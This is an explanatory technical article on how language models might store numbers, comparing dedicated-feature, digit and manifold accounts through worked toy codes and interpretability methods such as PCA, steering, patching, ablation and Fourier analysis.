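# Testing whether a neural network stores numbers on a compressed manifold or as one feature per number

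## Two accounts of how a network stores numbers

A language model is a neural network that predicts how a text continues. To continue "42 + 7 =" with 49, the model has to carry the 42 through its layers in some internal form. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the field that reverse-engineers trained networks, have two main accounts of that form. In one, the network activates a direction reserved for 42. In the other, all numbers lie along a shared curve, and 42 is a position on it. A model could add correctly either way, so distinguishing the two accounts requires measurements and experiments on its internal state.

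### Activations, directions and superposition

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In many models, a small number such as 42 is a single token. At each layer and token position, the network holds a vector, called its activation, with a few thousand entries in a model of several billion parameters. Nearly all current language models are transformers, in which each layer computes something from this vector and adds the result back to it. This running vector is called the residual stream. Any information the model holds about 42 first appears in the residual stream at the position of the token "42", mixed with everything else the layers have added there.

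*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) sets out the usual account of how one vector can carry many facts at once. Each feature, or property of the input, has its own direction in the space of activations. The activation is the sum of the directions of the features present, each scaled by the feature's strength. A later layer reads a feature by taking the dot product of the activation with that feature's direction. If all the directions are perpendicular, the dot product picks up only that feature.

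A space of d dimensions has room for only d perpendicular directions. In superposition, a network represents more features than it has dimensions by letting their directions overlap. Elhage and colleagues showed this in very small networks that had to compress five features into two dimensions and then reconstruct them. When the features were active most of the time, the network kept the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 90 percent of the time, it represented all five, with their directions arranged as a pentagon. Overlap causes interference, because a readout for one feature also picks up a little of every feature whose direction overlaps with it. A nonlinear step such as a ReLU, which passes positive values and turns negative ones into zero, can filter out small interference as long as few features are active together. Interference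 is low in a large space, because the number of almost perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the dimension.

The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) adopts a definition in which overlapping features are in superposition only if a single decoder can recover every one of them to a stated accuracy. Whether features count as recoverable then depends on the decoder. In the survey's smallest example, two features lie on one line, pointing in opposite directions. A pair of ReLUs reads both almost perfectly if the features are rare, but the best purely linear decoder captures half of each feature's variance however rare they are. A poor score from a linear probe (a linear map fitted to read a value off activations) therefore doesn't show that the value is missing.

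### Dedicated features and number manifolds

Take the whole numbers from 0 to 99, and write hₙ for the activation when the number is n. On the dedicated-feature account,

hₙ = wₙ + r,

where wₙ is a direction that stands for n and no other number, and r collects everything else in the activation. For 42 the network adds w₄₂ and leaves the other 99 directions off. In the strict version the hundred directions are perpendicular and take up a hundred dimensions. In the superposed version they overlap and fit into fewer.

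The Welch bound limits how small that overlap can be. For N directions of length 1 in k dimensions, at least one pair must have a dot product with an absolute value of at least √((N − k)/(k(N − 1))). With 100 numbers in 50 dimensions, every overlap could in principle be as small as about 0.10, but in 10 dimensions some pair must have an overlap of at least 0.30. Neither version of the account requires w₄₂ to lie closer to w₄₃ than to w₈₇.

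On the manifold account,

hₙ = Vγ(n) + r,

where γ is a smooth curve in a space of k dimensions, k is much smaller than 100, and V places that small space inside the activation space. Two different dimensions matter here. The intrinsic dimension is the number of coordinates needed to say where on the curve a point lies, which is 1, since n alone fixes the point. The embedding dimension is k, the size of the smallest flat subspace that contains the whole curve. A coiled spring has intrinsic dimension 1 and embedding dimension 3. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, build a general model of this kind, in which an activation is a sum of points on several manifolds. An ordinary feature direction is then the special case in which the manifold is a straight ray.

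The manifold account has a shorter history in language models. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) found the days of the week and the months of the year arranged in order around circles in GPT-2 and Mistral 7B. They also define when a multi-dimensional feature is reducible to simpler ones: some rotation and shift must split it into two parts that are either statistically independent or never active together. A set of dedicated directions is reducible if only one is active at a time, while a circle usually can't be split in either way.

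Two results from 2025 applied the idea to numbers. In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) fitted a generalized helix, which combines a straight line with circles of several periods, to three mid-sized models' representations of the numbers from 0 to 99. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, first published in October 2025, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026) found that Claude 3.5 Haiku tracks the number of characters in the current line of text on a curve in about six dimensions. They explain the curve as a trade-off. Giving each value its own perpendicular dimension is wasteful, but a single dimension does not keep neighbouring values distinct enough. A rippling curve in a few dimensions is a compromise between the two.

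### A straight line, or digits

An experiment that rules out one feature per number does not show that the network uses a curved manifold, because two simpler codes would also represent a hundred numbers in few dimensions.

The simplest manifold is a straight line for magnitude, hₙ = nv + b + r, where b is a fixed starting point and v is the direction in which activations move as the number grows. Linear probes often seem to support it, but they can also fit a curve well. Gurnee and colleagues used linear regression to predict the character count from the residual stream and explained 98.5 percent of the variance (R² = 0.985), although the counts lay on a curve. This can happen when a curve winds but also advances steadily in one direction, because position along that direction then increases almost linearly with the count. On a straight line, any linear readout rises or falls steadily, so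 one unit with a threshold can respond to "more than 42" but never to 42 alone, a limit that bending the line removes.

Digit features are a more serious competitor. Here the network stores 42 as a sum of two parts,

h₄₂ = t₄ + u₂ + r,

one direction for "tens digit 4" and another for "units digit 2". Twenty directions then cover all hundred numbers, and 42 shares one of its parts with 47 and the other with 92. The main evidence comes from Levy and Geva (2024), in *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10*, although their version has one circle per digit place where the plain version has ten separate directions. They trained probes on Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B with numbers up to 2,000. Reading each base-10 digit off its own circle gave every digit of the number correctly about 91 percent of the time in Llama and 92 percent in Mistral. Reading the whole value off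 a single circle of 2,000 positions worked less than 1 percent of the time.

That last figure is weaker evidence against a value code than it looks. Neighbours on such a circle sit 0.18 degrees apart, so a probe could nearly always miss the exact number and still get its rough size. The models' mistakes may be stronger evidence. Levy and Geva report that for a sum whose answer is 833, wrong answers such as 633 or 823, with one digit off, are more likely than 831 or 834. Llama 3 has a single token for each number up to 999, so its input does not split these numbers into digits. Gemma receives numbers digit by digit, so digit structure is less surprising there. *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models* (2025) describes clear digit clusters in Gemma, with a circular layout in the deeper layers.

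Digit circles and the generalized helix also share a circle. A circle for the units digit and a circle of period 10 both place 2, 12 and 42 at the same point, so finding that circle favours neither. They differ in how they represent the tens. On a circle for the tens digit, all the numbers from 30 to 39 share one point and 40 is at the next, while on a circle of period 100 each number is a little further around than the one before.

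### A hundred numbers on a circle

The distinction between dedicated features and a manifold is less sharp than it appears from the two formulas. Suppose a network places the numbers from 0 to 99 evenly around a circle of radius 1, with n at the angle 2πn/100. This is a number manifold with intrinsic dimension 1 and embedding dimension 2. Let w₄₂ be the direction from the centre to the point for 42, and take the dot product of each activation with it. The result is 1 for 42, cos(2π/100), or about 0.998, for 41 and 43, and lower for all other numbers. A unit with its threshold at 0.999 fires only for 42, and the same construction works for every other number. Someone who looked only at these hundred units would report a hundred dedicated features in heavy superposition.

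The circle leaves a much smaller gap between the readout for the right number and those for its neighbours. With a hundred numbers, the gap is 1 − cos(2π/100), or about 0.002, compared with 1 for perpendicular directions. For N numbers it is roughly 2π²/N², so storing ten times as many numbers makes it a hundred times smaller. If the activation for 42 is 0.2 percent too short, it falls below the threshold and the unit does not fire. A network that compares all hundred readouts and takes the largest is more robust, because a change in length scales them all equally. It errs only when noise pushes the activation about 0.03 sideways along the circle. The circle also handles two numbers at once poorly, because the activations for 41 and 43 add up to a vector that points exactly at 42.

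The width of a network's middle layer can affect which of the two arrangements it learns. In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) trained small autoencoders, which compress an input and then reconstruct it, on twelve features whose correlations form a cycle, like those of the months. When the middle layer had fewer than six dimensions, the ReLU version arranged the features in a circle. With six to ten dimensions, it arranged them in pairs of opposite directions, and as the width reached twelve, the directions became perpendicular. The features and the data were the same throughout. A circle in a trained model could therefore be twelve separate features compressed into fewer dimensions, and Shi and colleagues consider the true dimension of the day and month features an open question because of this rival explanation.

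Prieto and colleagues distinguish two kinds of feature by what the network needs to read from them. A presence-coding feature marks whether something is there ("this token is 42"). Such features form an ordered shape only if they are correlated in the data and the network has too few dimensions to keep them separate. A value-coding feature is a quantity the network reads linearly, such as the sine or cosine of an angle. Their example is a network trained on modular addition, where numbers wrap around like hours on a clock. Each pair of numbers occurs only once in the data, so correlations can't produce a circle. A circle still appears because the network computes with sines and cosines. Accuracy fell from 100 to 94 percent when they kept only the subspace containing those values, and to 3 percent when they removed it. They propose checking whether the geometry follows patterns of co-occurrence.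 This check probably does little to separate the two cases for numbers in ordinary text, since consecutive years and page numbers tend to occur together.

Both accounts can be true of the same representation. Gurnee and colleagues describe their line-count curve both as a curve and as a family of ten features that tile it, each active on one stretch. So finding a direction that picks out 42 does little to show which account is right. Better evidence comes from how many dimensions the numbers jointly fill, whether their arrangement follows numerical order, and, above all, what the model does when an experimenter moves the activation to a place between or beyond the numbers used to find the structure.

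### Four ways of testing

Principal component analysis describes the arrangement of the numbers without intervening on the model. Researchers average the activations for each number over many prompts to get one centroid per number, then find the perpendicular directions along which the centroids vary most, in order of variance. The number of components needed to cover most of the variance estimates the embedding dimension, and a plot of the leading components shows whether the numbers lie in order. In GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, Kantamneni and Tegmark found that the first component increases roughly linearly with the number from 0 to 99. The method counts only flat dimensions, so a circle gives two components even though one coordinate locates any point on it. It also does not show whether later layers use the structure it finds.

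Steering is an intervention in which the experimenter shifts or replaces an activation in the middle of a run and observes how the output changes. To push a model from 42 towards 43, one can add increasing fractions of the difference between their centroids. Bhalla and colleagues moved activations in Llama 3.1 8B in small steps from the centroid of "Wednesday" to that of "Thursday", and the probabilities of the relevant output tokens changed smoothly. The path matters because a straight line between distant points on a curve leaves the curve, and the model may then receive an activation unlike any that occurred in training.

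Activation patching replaces an activation in one run of a model with an activation from another run. For example, an experimenter runs "42 + 7 =" and stores the activation at the token "42", then runs "15 + 7 =" and replaces the activation at "15" with the stored one. If the score for 49 goes up, the patched activation carried information about the 42 that the model uses. Kantamneni and Tegmark measured the change in the logit, the raw score a model gives a token before converting scores into probabilities, and averaged it over 100 pairs of prompts. The experimenter can also patch in only part of the activation, or a reconstruction of it from a fitted curve, and compare the effect with that of the full patch. If a reconstruction produces most of the full effect, it has kept most of the information the model uses to add.

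Ablation removes part of a network's activation and measures how performance suffers. For a direction w of length 1, the experimenter replaces the activation h with h − (h·w)w, which sets its component along w to zero; a common variant sets the component to its average instead. If 42 had its own direction, perpendicular to those of the other numbers, removing it would damage only 42. Under superposition, removing a direction also removes part of every feature that overlaps with it, which is why Elhage and colleagues warn that one can't simply remove a direction even after identifying it as a feature. On the circle of a hundred numbers, the damage is widespread because removing the direction of 42 flattens the circle to a line, where 42 coincides with 92 and 43 with 91.

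## What each account predicts, worked out on a small example

A test can separate the accounts only if they predict different results. We can work out those results by hand for the four artificial codes below. Each code represents a number n from 0 to 99 by a vector x(n) of length 1, so the dot product of any two vectors is the cosine of the angle between them. The codes omit the remainder r that a real activation also contains.

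### Four codes for the numbers from 0 to 99

In the *perpendicular code*, each number has its own axis in a space of 100 dimensions. This is the strict form of the dedicated-feature account.

The *superposed code* also has one direction per number, but the directions are random and the space has only 20 dimensions. The Welch bound implies that at least one pair of these directions must overlap by 0.20 or more.

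The *digit code* has 20 perpendicular directions, ten for the tens digit and ten for the units digit. The vector for 42 is

x(42) = (t₄ + u₂)/√2,

and the numbers from 0 to 9 have the tens digit 0.

The *two-circle code* places each number on two circles at once:

x(n) = (cos(2πn/10), sin(2πn/10), cos(2πn/100), sin(2πn/100))/√2.

In this example, the manifold account represents each number by its positions on two circles, one that repeats every 10 numbers and one that repeats every 100. The number 42 sits at 72 degrees on the first circle and 151.2 degrees on the second. This setup simplifies the generalized helix, which Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted with periods 2, 5, 10 and 100. Circles are a reasonable choice for the manifold account, since *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers* (2025) reports wave-like number representations in six models from three families.

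We read a number off a vector h by computing the score h·x(m) for every candidate m and taking the candidate with the highest score. A real model may read its activations differently, so the scores below show what information is easy to read from the vector.

| Measurement | Perpendicular | Superposed | Digit | Two-circle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Principal components and their share of the variance | 99 at 1.0% each | at most 20, from about 1.5% to 10.5% | 18 at 5.6% each | 4 at 25% each |
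| Cosine at distance 1 | 0 | unordered, typical size 0.22 | 0.5 within a decade, otherwise 0 | 0.90 |
| Cosine at distance 5 | 0 | unordered, typical size 0.22 | 0.5 within a decade, otherwise 0 | −0.02 |
| Cosine at distance 10 | 0 | unordered, typical size 0.22 | 0.5 | 0.90 |
| Midpoint of 41 and 43: score for 42, score for 41 | 0, 0.5 | about 0, about 0.5 | 0.50, 0.75 | 0.90, 0.83 |
| Number read after copying the units part of 42 into 18 | no units part | no units part | 12 | 22 |
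| Squared length 43 loses when 42's direction is removed | 0 | about 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.82 |
| Squared length 87 loses when 42's direction is removed | 0 | about 0.05 | 0 | 0.95 |
| Total loss of the other 99 numbers | 0 | about 5 | 4.5 | 24 |

### Counting the components

Principal component analysis starts by subtracting the mean of the hundred vectors. In the perpendicular code, the mean is 0.01 on every axis, and subtracting it removes the one direction in which all coordinates are equal. The remaining 99 dimensions are interchangeable, so each has 1/99 of the variance. Elhage and colleagues point out that removing this direction turns perpendicular features into a regular simplex, the higher-dimensional version of an equilateral triangle or regular tetrahedron, and they call it the "minimal possible superposition". The cosine between any two numbers' vectors changes from 0 to −1/99.

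The superposed code can't have more components than its space has dimensions. The components' shares of the variance are uneven because a hundred random points never vary equally along all 20 dimensions. The Marchenko–Pastur law, which describes how variance is spread across the components of random data, gives a range of roughly 1.5 to 10.5 percent for these shares.

In the digit code, the tens and units digits vary independently, so the two halves of the vector do too. Each half represents its ten digits with ten perpendicular directions, and subtracting the mean removes one dimension, which leaves 9 + 9 = 18 components with equal variance. Subtracting the mean removes no dimensions from the two-circle code, because its hundred points are balanced around the centre of both circles. Each of its four coordinates has a quarter of the variance.

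The shares are equal because these codes use equal weights, which real models may not do. Kantamneni and Tegmark found that in GPT-J the circles with longer periods are larger. If the slow circle had twice the radius of the fast one, the shares would be 40, 40, 10 and 10 percent. There would still be four components, so the number of components is a more reliable prediction than their shares.

### Cosines between numbers

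In the perpendicular code all cosines are 0 by construction. In the superposed code they scatter around 0 with a standard deviation of 1/√20, or about 0.22, and 42 is no more likely to resemble 43 than to resemble 87.

Two different numbers in the digit code have a cosine of 0.5 if they share a tens digit or a units digit, and 0 if they share neither. Of the 99 pairs at distance 1, 90 lie within a decade and so share their tens digit. The other 9, such as 39 and 40, share neither digit. At distance 5, only 50 of the 95 pairs share a digit, but at distance 10 every pair shares its units digit.

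For two numbers at distance d, the two-circle code gives

cosine = ½[cos(2πd/10) + cos(2πd/100)].

At distance 1, the similarity is ½(0.809 + 0.998) = 0.90. At distance 5, the fast hand points the opposite way, so the similarity is ½(−1 + 0.951) = −0.02. At distance 10, the fast hand is back where it started, and the similarity is ½(1 + 0.809) = 0.90. This pattern, in which similarity falls, turns negative and rises again, is called ringing.

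Ringing alone is weak evidence for a curve, however, because subtracting the mean also produces it in the digit code. After the subtraction, the cosine is 0.44 between numbers that share a digit and −0.11 between numbers that do not. For example, the cosine of 42 with each of 43 through 49 is 0.44, then it is −0.11 with 50 and 51, and 0.44 again with 52.

A number manifold can be a set of dedicated directions with most of the dimensions removed, and the two-circle code is related to the perpendicular code in this way. In both codes, the cosine between two numbers' vectors depends only on the distance between the numbers, if 99 counts as the neighbour of 0. A table of cosines with this property is called circulant, and Gurnee and colleagues use the fact that its principal components are always sine and cosine waves. The perpendicular code contains all 99 non-constant waves in equal strength.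 Keeping only the four waves with periods 10 and 100, and rescaling the vectors to length 1, produces the two-circle code. Gurnee and colleagues explain the ringing in Claude 3.5 Haiku's character counts in the same way.

A unit that reads along x(42) can respond to 42 alone under all four codes if its threshold is high enough, as it can on the single circle of period 100. The highest score for any other number is 0 in the perpendicular code, usually around 0.5 in the superposed code, 0.5 in the digit code and 0.90 in the two-circle code. In the two-circle code, the margin between 42's score and the next-highest score is about fifty times that of the single circle. A sparse autoencoder, a network trained to rewrite activations as sums of a few directions from a large dictionary, could therefore contain a "42" direction under any of the four codes.

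### Moving halfway between two numbers

Suppose an experimenter steers to the midpoint of 41 and 43. In the perpendicular code, this point scores 0.5 for 41 and for 43, because it contains half of each number's direction, and 0 for 42, because it contains none of 42's. The superposed code gives the same scores with noise added. The score for 42 varies around 0 with a standard deviation of 0.16, as does the score for any other number outside the pair, and it would exceed the score for 41 in fewer than one in a hundred triples like 41, 42 and 43.

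In the digit code, the midpoint is (t₄ + ½u₁ + ½u₃)/√2. The number 42 scores 0.50 because its tens digit matches, but so does every other number in the forties except 41 and 43, which score 0.75. A rise in the score for 42 therefore isn't enough, and an experimenter should compare that score with those of 41, 43 and other numbers in the forties.

In the two-circle code, the midpoint lies in the direction of 42 on both circles. The score is 0.90 for 42 and ½(1 + 0.65) = 0.83 for 41 and 43. This is the only one of the four codes in which the midpoint reads as 42.

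### Copying part of a number

Copying the whole vector for 42 into a run with 18 gives 42 under all four codes, so a full activation patch shows only that the number is stored at that place. Copying part of the vector is more informative. In the digit code, replacing the units part of 18 with the units part of 42 gives t₁ + u₂, which represents 12.

The closest equivalent in the two-circle code is to copy the fast circle. The fast hand then points to numbers ending in 2, while the slow hand stays at 18. The best match is 22, the number ending in 2 closest to 18, with a score of 0.98 against 0.96 for 12. This margin is small enough that noise could easily hide it in a single pair of prompts, but the prediction can be tested over many pairs. Copying the slow circle of 42 into 18 instead gives 38, whereas copying the tens digit gives 48.

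The perpendicular and superposed codes have no part that represents a units digit. An experimenter can copy the component along x(42), but the direction for 18 remains. In the perpendicular code, the result is x(18) + x(42), which scores 1 for both 18 and 42.

### Removing one number's direction

Let c be the cosine between x(m) and x(n). Removing the direction of x(n) from x(m) leaves x(m) − c·x(n), which has squared length 1 − 2c² + c² = 1 − c². The vector x(m) therefore loses c² of its squared length, so the cosines above determine every loss.

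In the perpendicular code, only 42 is affected. In the superposed code, the other numbers lose an average of 1/20 of their squared length, and the loss is unrelated to their distance from 42. In the digit code, the 18 numbers that share a tens or units digit with 42 lose a quarter of their squared length, and the other 81 lose nothing.

In the two-circle code, the loss does not fade steadily with distance from 42. The neighbours 41 and 43 lose 0.82, as do 32 and 52, while 47 loses almost nothing. 87 and 97 lose the most, 0.95, because their cosine with 42 is −0.98. The loss is the squared cosine, so removing a direction also damages numbers that point the opposite way. This uneven pattern should not be counted as evidence against a number manifold.

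Elhage and colleagues use the sum of these squared cosines in their measure of a feature's dimensionality, the fraction of a dimension the feature has to itself. For vectors of length 1, dimensionality is 1 divided by the sum of the feature's squared cosines with all features, including itself. A number has a dimensionality of 1 in the perpendicular code, about 0.17 in the superposed code, 0.18 in the digit code and 0.04 in the two-circle code. In the two-circle code, the dimensionalities of all hundred numbers add up to 4, the number of dimensions in the code.

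The total damage therefore mostly reflects how crowded the space is. With a hundred random directions in four dimensions, the average damage would be at least as large as with the two-circle code. Evidence for an ordered curve has to come from which numbers are damaged.

### When dedicated features are not random

The entries for the superposed code assume random directions, which training may not produce. Elhage and colleagues found in toy models that features that never occur together tend to take opposite directions when they have to overlap. Numbers at a single token position never occur together, since a token can't be both 42 and 87. A superposed code in 50 dimensions could therefore consist of 50 opposite pairs. Each number would have a cosine of −1 with its partner and 0 with the rest, and removing its direction would also erase its partner but no other number.

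Prieto and colleagues found that correlated features can also fall into order, both with their twelve artificial features and with real text. For the real text, they trained autoencoders on lists of which of 10,000 common words appeared in passages from Wikipedia. With a narrow middle layer, the directions for the months and for the first ten Roman numerals were both in order. As the layer widened, the directions for the months became perpendicular first, while those for the numerals still formed an ordered structure. Each numeral was a separate input feature, so ordered cosines are evidence against random directions but do not rule out dedicated features.

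### Why the spectrum cannot show order

Suppose we shuffle the labels of the two-circle code, so that the vector for 42 now belongs to 7 and the vector for 43 to 91. The hundred points stay where they were. Their covariance is an average over all points, whatever their labels, so there are still four principal components with 25 percent of the variance each. But the numbers are no longer in order along the manifold. The cosine between neighbouring numbers now averages about 0, with a typical size of 0.49, and the midpoint of the vectors for 41 and 43 is no more likely to read as 42 than as any other number outside the pair.

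A low dimension is therefore evidence only of compression, and testing for numerical order requires using the number labels. One can plot cosine similarity against numerical distance, or fit a curve as a function of n and repeat the fit after shuffling the numbers. Kantamneni and Tegmark ran such a control and found that patching in a helix fitted to randomly ordered numbers had no causal effect on the model. Without this control, a flexible curve might seem to fit only because it has many adjustable coefficients.

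### Why a straight path can miss a number on the curve

Steering in a straight line from 40 to 50 fails to reach 45 even in the two-circle code. The fast hand is at 0 for both endpoints, so a straight path between them moves only the slow hand, but for 45 the fast hand points the opposite way. The score for 45 stays at −0.02 along the whole path. At the midpoint, 40 and 50 both score 0.95.

The perpendicular code gives 45 a score of 0 on the same path, so by this measure the manifold does slightly worse than dedicated directions. Making the slow circle larger helps very little. At the midpoint, 45 would score higher than 40 only if the fast circle accounted for less than about 2.3 percent of the squared length.

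Turning both hands together avoids the problem because the vector then follows the curve. Halfway along, the slow hand has moved 18 degrees, the fast hand has made half a turn, and the vector is exactly x(45). A failed straight-line interpolation is therefore hard to interpret unless the experimenter also tries a path along a fitted curve. Short steps are safer. From 41 to 43, for example, the straight line stays close enough to the curve to pick out 42.

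### Why predicting a held-out number does not prove a curve

If a fit made without 42 correctly predicts where 42 lies, the numbers must share some structure. It is tempting to conclude that they lie on a curve. But the digit code passes this test perfectly, because

x(42) = x(41) + x(52) − x(51).

The vector for 41 contains the tens digit 4 and an unwanted units digit 1. Adding the vector for 52 and subtracting the vector for 51 cancels the unwanted parts and leaves t₄ + u₂, the vector for 42. The error is exactly zero even though the code contains no smooth curve.

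The same formula nearly works in the two-circle code. The fast circle adds no error because 41 and 51 have the same position on it. On the slow circle, the step from 41 to 42 points in a slightly different direction from the step from 51 to 52, so the predicted vector is off by 0.027. In the perpendicular code, the predicted vector is off by 2, which is more than the length of any of the vectors. An accurate prediction therefore rules out a separate, unrelated direction for each number, but it is consistent with both a digit code and a curve.

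A common check is whether the subspace fitted to the other numbers contains the held-out number, here 42. The superposed code passes this check too, because the 99 other random directions already span all 20 dimensions. To distinguish the two accounts, the fit has to predict where in the subspace 42 lies from the number itself.

A network can store positions correctly without curvature. Prieto and colleagues trained a small network to judge whether one American city lies north-west, south-east and so on of another. A linear probe fitted to some of the cities predicted the coordinates of the others with R² = 0.98, so the network had stored a flat map.

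Predicting 40 from x(39) + x(50) − x(49) is a stronger test because it crosses a decade boundary, where the units digit returns to 0 and the tens digit changes. The two-circle code again misses by 0.027, but the digit code now misses by 1.73. An experimenter can also leave out all the forties. In the digit code, t₄ then appears in none of the remaining vectors, so a fit can recover only the units half of 42. In the two-circle code, sines and cosines of the right periods, fitted to the other ninety numbers, still place 42 exactly.

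Even this test does not rule out a digit code with one circle for the units digit and another for the tens digit. Levy and Geva read each digit off its own circle in this way, and the tens digits 3 and 5 would indicate where a missing 4 belongs. Like the two-circle code, this code has four components at 25 percent each, and its cosines within a decade are nearly the same. The two codes differ at the midpoint of 39 and 41. With digit circles, the tens position falls halfway between 3 and 4, and 30 and 40 tie at 0.86. With the two-circle code, the midpoint decodes as 40, which scores 0.90 against 0.83 for the endpoints. The partial patch also separates the codes, since copying the units circle of 42 into 18 gives 12 with digit circles.

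*Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations* (2026) calls digit-wise coding the most significant threat to accepting an apparent geometry of magnitude as real. In its analysis, the logarithm of the number explained 55 to 63 percent of the variation in distances between representations, and the digit count explained 8 to 15 percent. That comparison doesn't test the digit code described here, because the digit count is always one or two for numbers from 0 to 99, while the digit code distinguishes all twenty digits, ten in each place.

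### Digits and circles in the Fourier spectrum

The Fourier transform offers another way to separate ten digit directions from a smooth circle. It splits the sequence x(0), x(1), ..., x(99) into waves and measures the power of each. Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Convergent Evolution*, define the transform at frequency ν as

F(ν) = (1/√N) Σₙ x(n)e^(−2πiνn),

where N is the number of vectors, here 100, and the power is the squared length of F(ν). The waves that repeat every ten numbers have the frequencies ℓ/10, with ℓ from 0 to 9. The first is constant, and the other nine are the harmonics of period 10.

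Fu and colleagues prove that the power at these frequencies depends only on the ten class means, the average vectors of the numbers that end in 0, in 1 and so on. The power at ℓ/10 is N/10 times the squared length of the transform of those means. In the digit code, the class mean for units digit r is u_r/√2 plus a constant, which drops out when ℓ is not 0. This leaves a sum of ten perpendicular vectors, each multiplied by a number whose size doesn't depend on ℓ. The squared length is therefore always ½, and the power is 10 × ½ = 5 at all nine harmonics.

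The two-circle code has power 25 at ℓ = 1 and ℓ = 9, and none at the seven harmonics between them. Since ℓ and 10 − ℓ describe the same wave, the nine harmonics cover only five distinct periods: 10, 5, 10/3, 5/2 and 2. Digit features produce peaks at all five, while a circle of period 10 produces a peak only at period 10.

Fu and colleagues found peaks at periods 2, 5 and 10 in every pretrained model they examined. These peaks therefore fit a set of circles with those periods, but ten digit features would also produce them. The two accounts differ at periods 10/3 and 5/2, where perpendicular digit features predict as much power as at 10 or 5, and the generalized helix predicts none. This comparison cannot rule out Levy and Geva's digit circles, because their units circle has the same spectrum as the fast circle here.

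Power at a harmonic also does not guarantee that a linear probe can read the units digit. Fu and colleagues prove this with a code on a single line, e(n) = A(n mod T) + B⌊n/T⌋, where T is the period and ⌊n/T⌋ is n/T rounded down. Setting T = 10, A = 1 and B = 10 gives e(n) = n, the ordinary number line. Its nine harmonics have a total power of 825, with no peaks, but Fu and colleagues' argument implies that no linear classifier can get the units digit right for more than 19 of the hundred numbers. Linear probes can also fail when there are clear peaks. An LSTM, an older type of recurrent network, had more power at period 10 than a transformer trained on the same text, but linear probes read the units digit from it no better than chance.

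## Choosing the numbers, the prompts and the layer

The four artificial codes represented only numbers. An activation from a real model also reflects how the tokenizer split the number, how many digits it has, what the sentence is about and how many layers have processed it. Some of these factors vary with the number and can be mistaken for number geometry. An experimenter can control most of them, but only by designing the prompts with them in mind.

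### Range and tokenizer

Numbers that have their own token are the easiest to test, because a single activation then holds the whole number. Kantamneni and Tegmark report that these numbers run from 0 to 361 in GPT-J (with a space before the number), 0 to 557 in Pythia-6.9B and 0 to 999 in Llama 3.1 8B. *Value-Aware Numerical Representations for Transformer Language Models* (2026) lists the Qwen models, Google's PaLM and the early Llama models among the families that instead split every number into digits.

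Some models, such as Qwen2.5, split numbers into single digits, so 42 becomes "4" and then "2". Each position can draw only on itself and earlier positions, so the number is best read at its last digit. The input vector there is the one for "2", the same as in 12 and 92. Before the first layer, it encodes the units digit perfectly and the tens digit not at all, and attention has to bring the tens digit in. Digit structure in the early layers is therefore almost guaranteed and is weak evidence of how the model represents value. Levy and Geva left out the first three layers when averaging their probe results because the model needs a few layers to combine the tokens of a number.

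The tokenizer also affects what a network learns. Fu and colleagues trained transformers from scratch on addition, with one token for each number up to 999. When the numbers had up to nine digits, every output token was a sum modulo 1,000 (plus any carry), and the networks learned periodic codes from which a probe could read the units digit. When each number fitted into one token, the code depended on the optimizer and the random seed, and probe accuracy stayed near chance. Testing two models with different tokenizers is therefore sensible.

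The exact length of the range matters for Fourier analysis. Kantamneni and Tegmark saw a clear peak at period 2 in GPT-J with 360 numbers, but not with 361. The Fourier transform of an odd number of points has no frequency of exactly ½, so the power at period 2 spreads over neighbouring frequencies. This doesn't happen with 100 numbers for periods 2, 5, 10 and 100.

Round numbers are also more common in text than their neighbours. Fu and colleagues found peaks at periods 2, 5 and 10 just in how often each number token occurs, without using a model. They then trained a transformer on text in which they had replaced each number with a random draw from those token frequencies. The peaks still appeared in the transformer, but probes could no longer read the units digit. An analysis of periodic structure should therefore include each number's frequency in text as a control variable.

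### Breaks at 10 and 100

A smooth representation can look discontinuous if the range includes both two-digit and three-digit numbers. Kantamneni and Tegmark found a sharp jump at 100 in the first principal component of GPT-J's representations of numbers up to 360. They concluded that three-digit numbers are represented differently and fitted their helix only to 0 to 99. A researcher who kept the full range might mistake the jump for evidence against a manifold, or might blame the steering method if steering from 95 to 105 failed.

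The jump also appears in models other than GPT-J. Cacioli (2026), in *Categorical Perception in Large Language Model Hidden States*, measured distances between the centroids of numbers in six models from five families. He compared two predictions of these distances: the difference between the numbers' logarithms, and the same difference plus a fixed penalty of 1 for pairs on opposite sides of a digit-count boundary. For the numbers 4 to 20, with the boundary at 10, the penalty improved the average rank correlation by 0.02 to 0.09, depending on the model. For 70 to 130, with the boundary at 100, the improvement was 0.16 to 0.48. A false boundary at 15 made the prediction worse, and one at 150 improved the correlation by at most 0.04.

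The two real boundaries are hard to compare using these figures. With natural logarithms, the largest difference between 70 and 130 is 0.62, so a penalty of 1 ranks every pair across the boundary above every pair within a group. Between 4 and 20 the largest difference is 1.61, so the penalty has less effect on the ranking. A direct measurement is easier to interpret. The step from 9 to 10 was 1.4 to 2.3 times as long as the average step elsewhere in the range.

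Llama 3 shows the effect at both boundaries even though 9, 10, 99 and 100 are each a single token. The numbers tested should therefore have the same digit count as well as being single tokens. The range 10 to 99 meets the first condition, so digit count cannot explain any difference between two numbers in it. If the range is wider, such as 1 to 1,000, an experimenter has to separate digit count from magnitude statistically, because the two rise together.

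### Digit strings and magnitude

Keeping the digit count constant does not control for the digits themselves. Levy and Geva's digit probes worked best in base 10. In base 5 they recovered the whole number 67 percent of the time in Llama 3 8B and 72 percent in Mistral 7B, and in bases other than 5 and 10 they did so at most 16 percent of the time.

The models' errors also tend to fall on individual digits. When Llama 3 8B added seven numbers, most of its errors were exact multiples of 10 or 100. In sums of four to eight numbers, about 80 percent of the errors affected a single digit, often not the units digit. Levy and Geva also asked the model which of two numbers was larger when they differed in only one digit. It was right 94 percent of the time when the units digit differed, 97 percent for the tens and 92 percent for the hundreds. A model that compared positions on a number line should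 do best on the hundreds, where the numbers are furthest apart.

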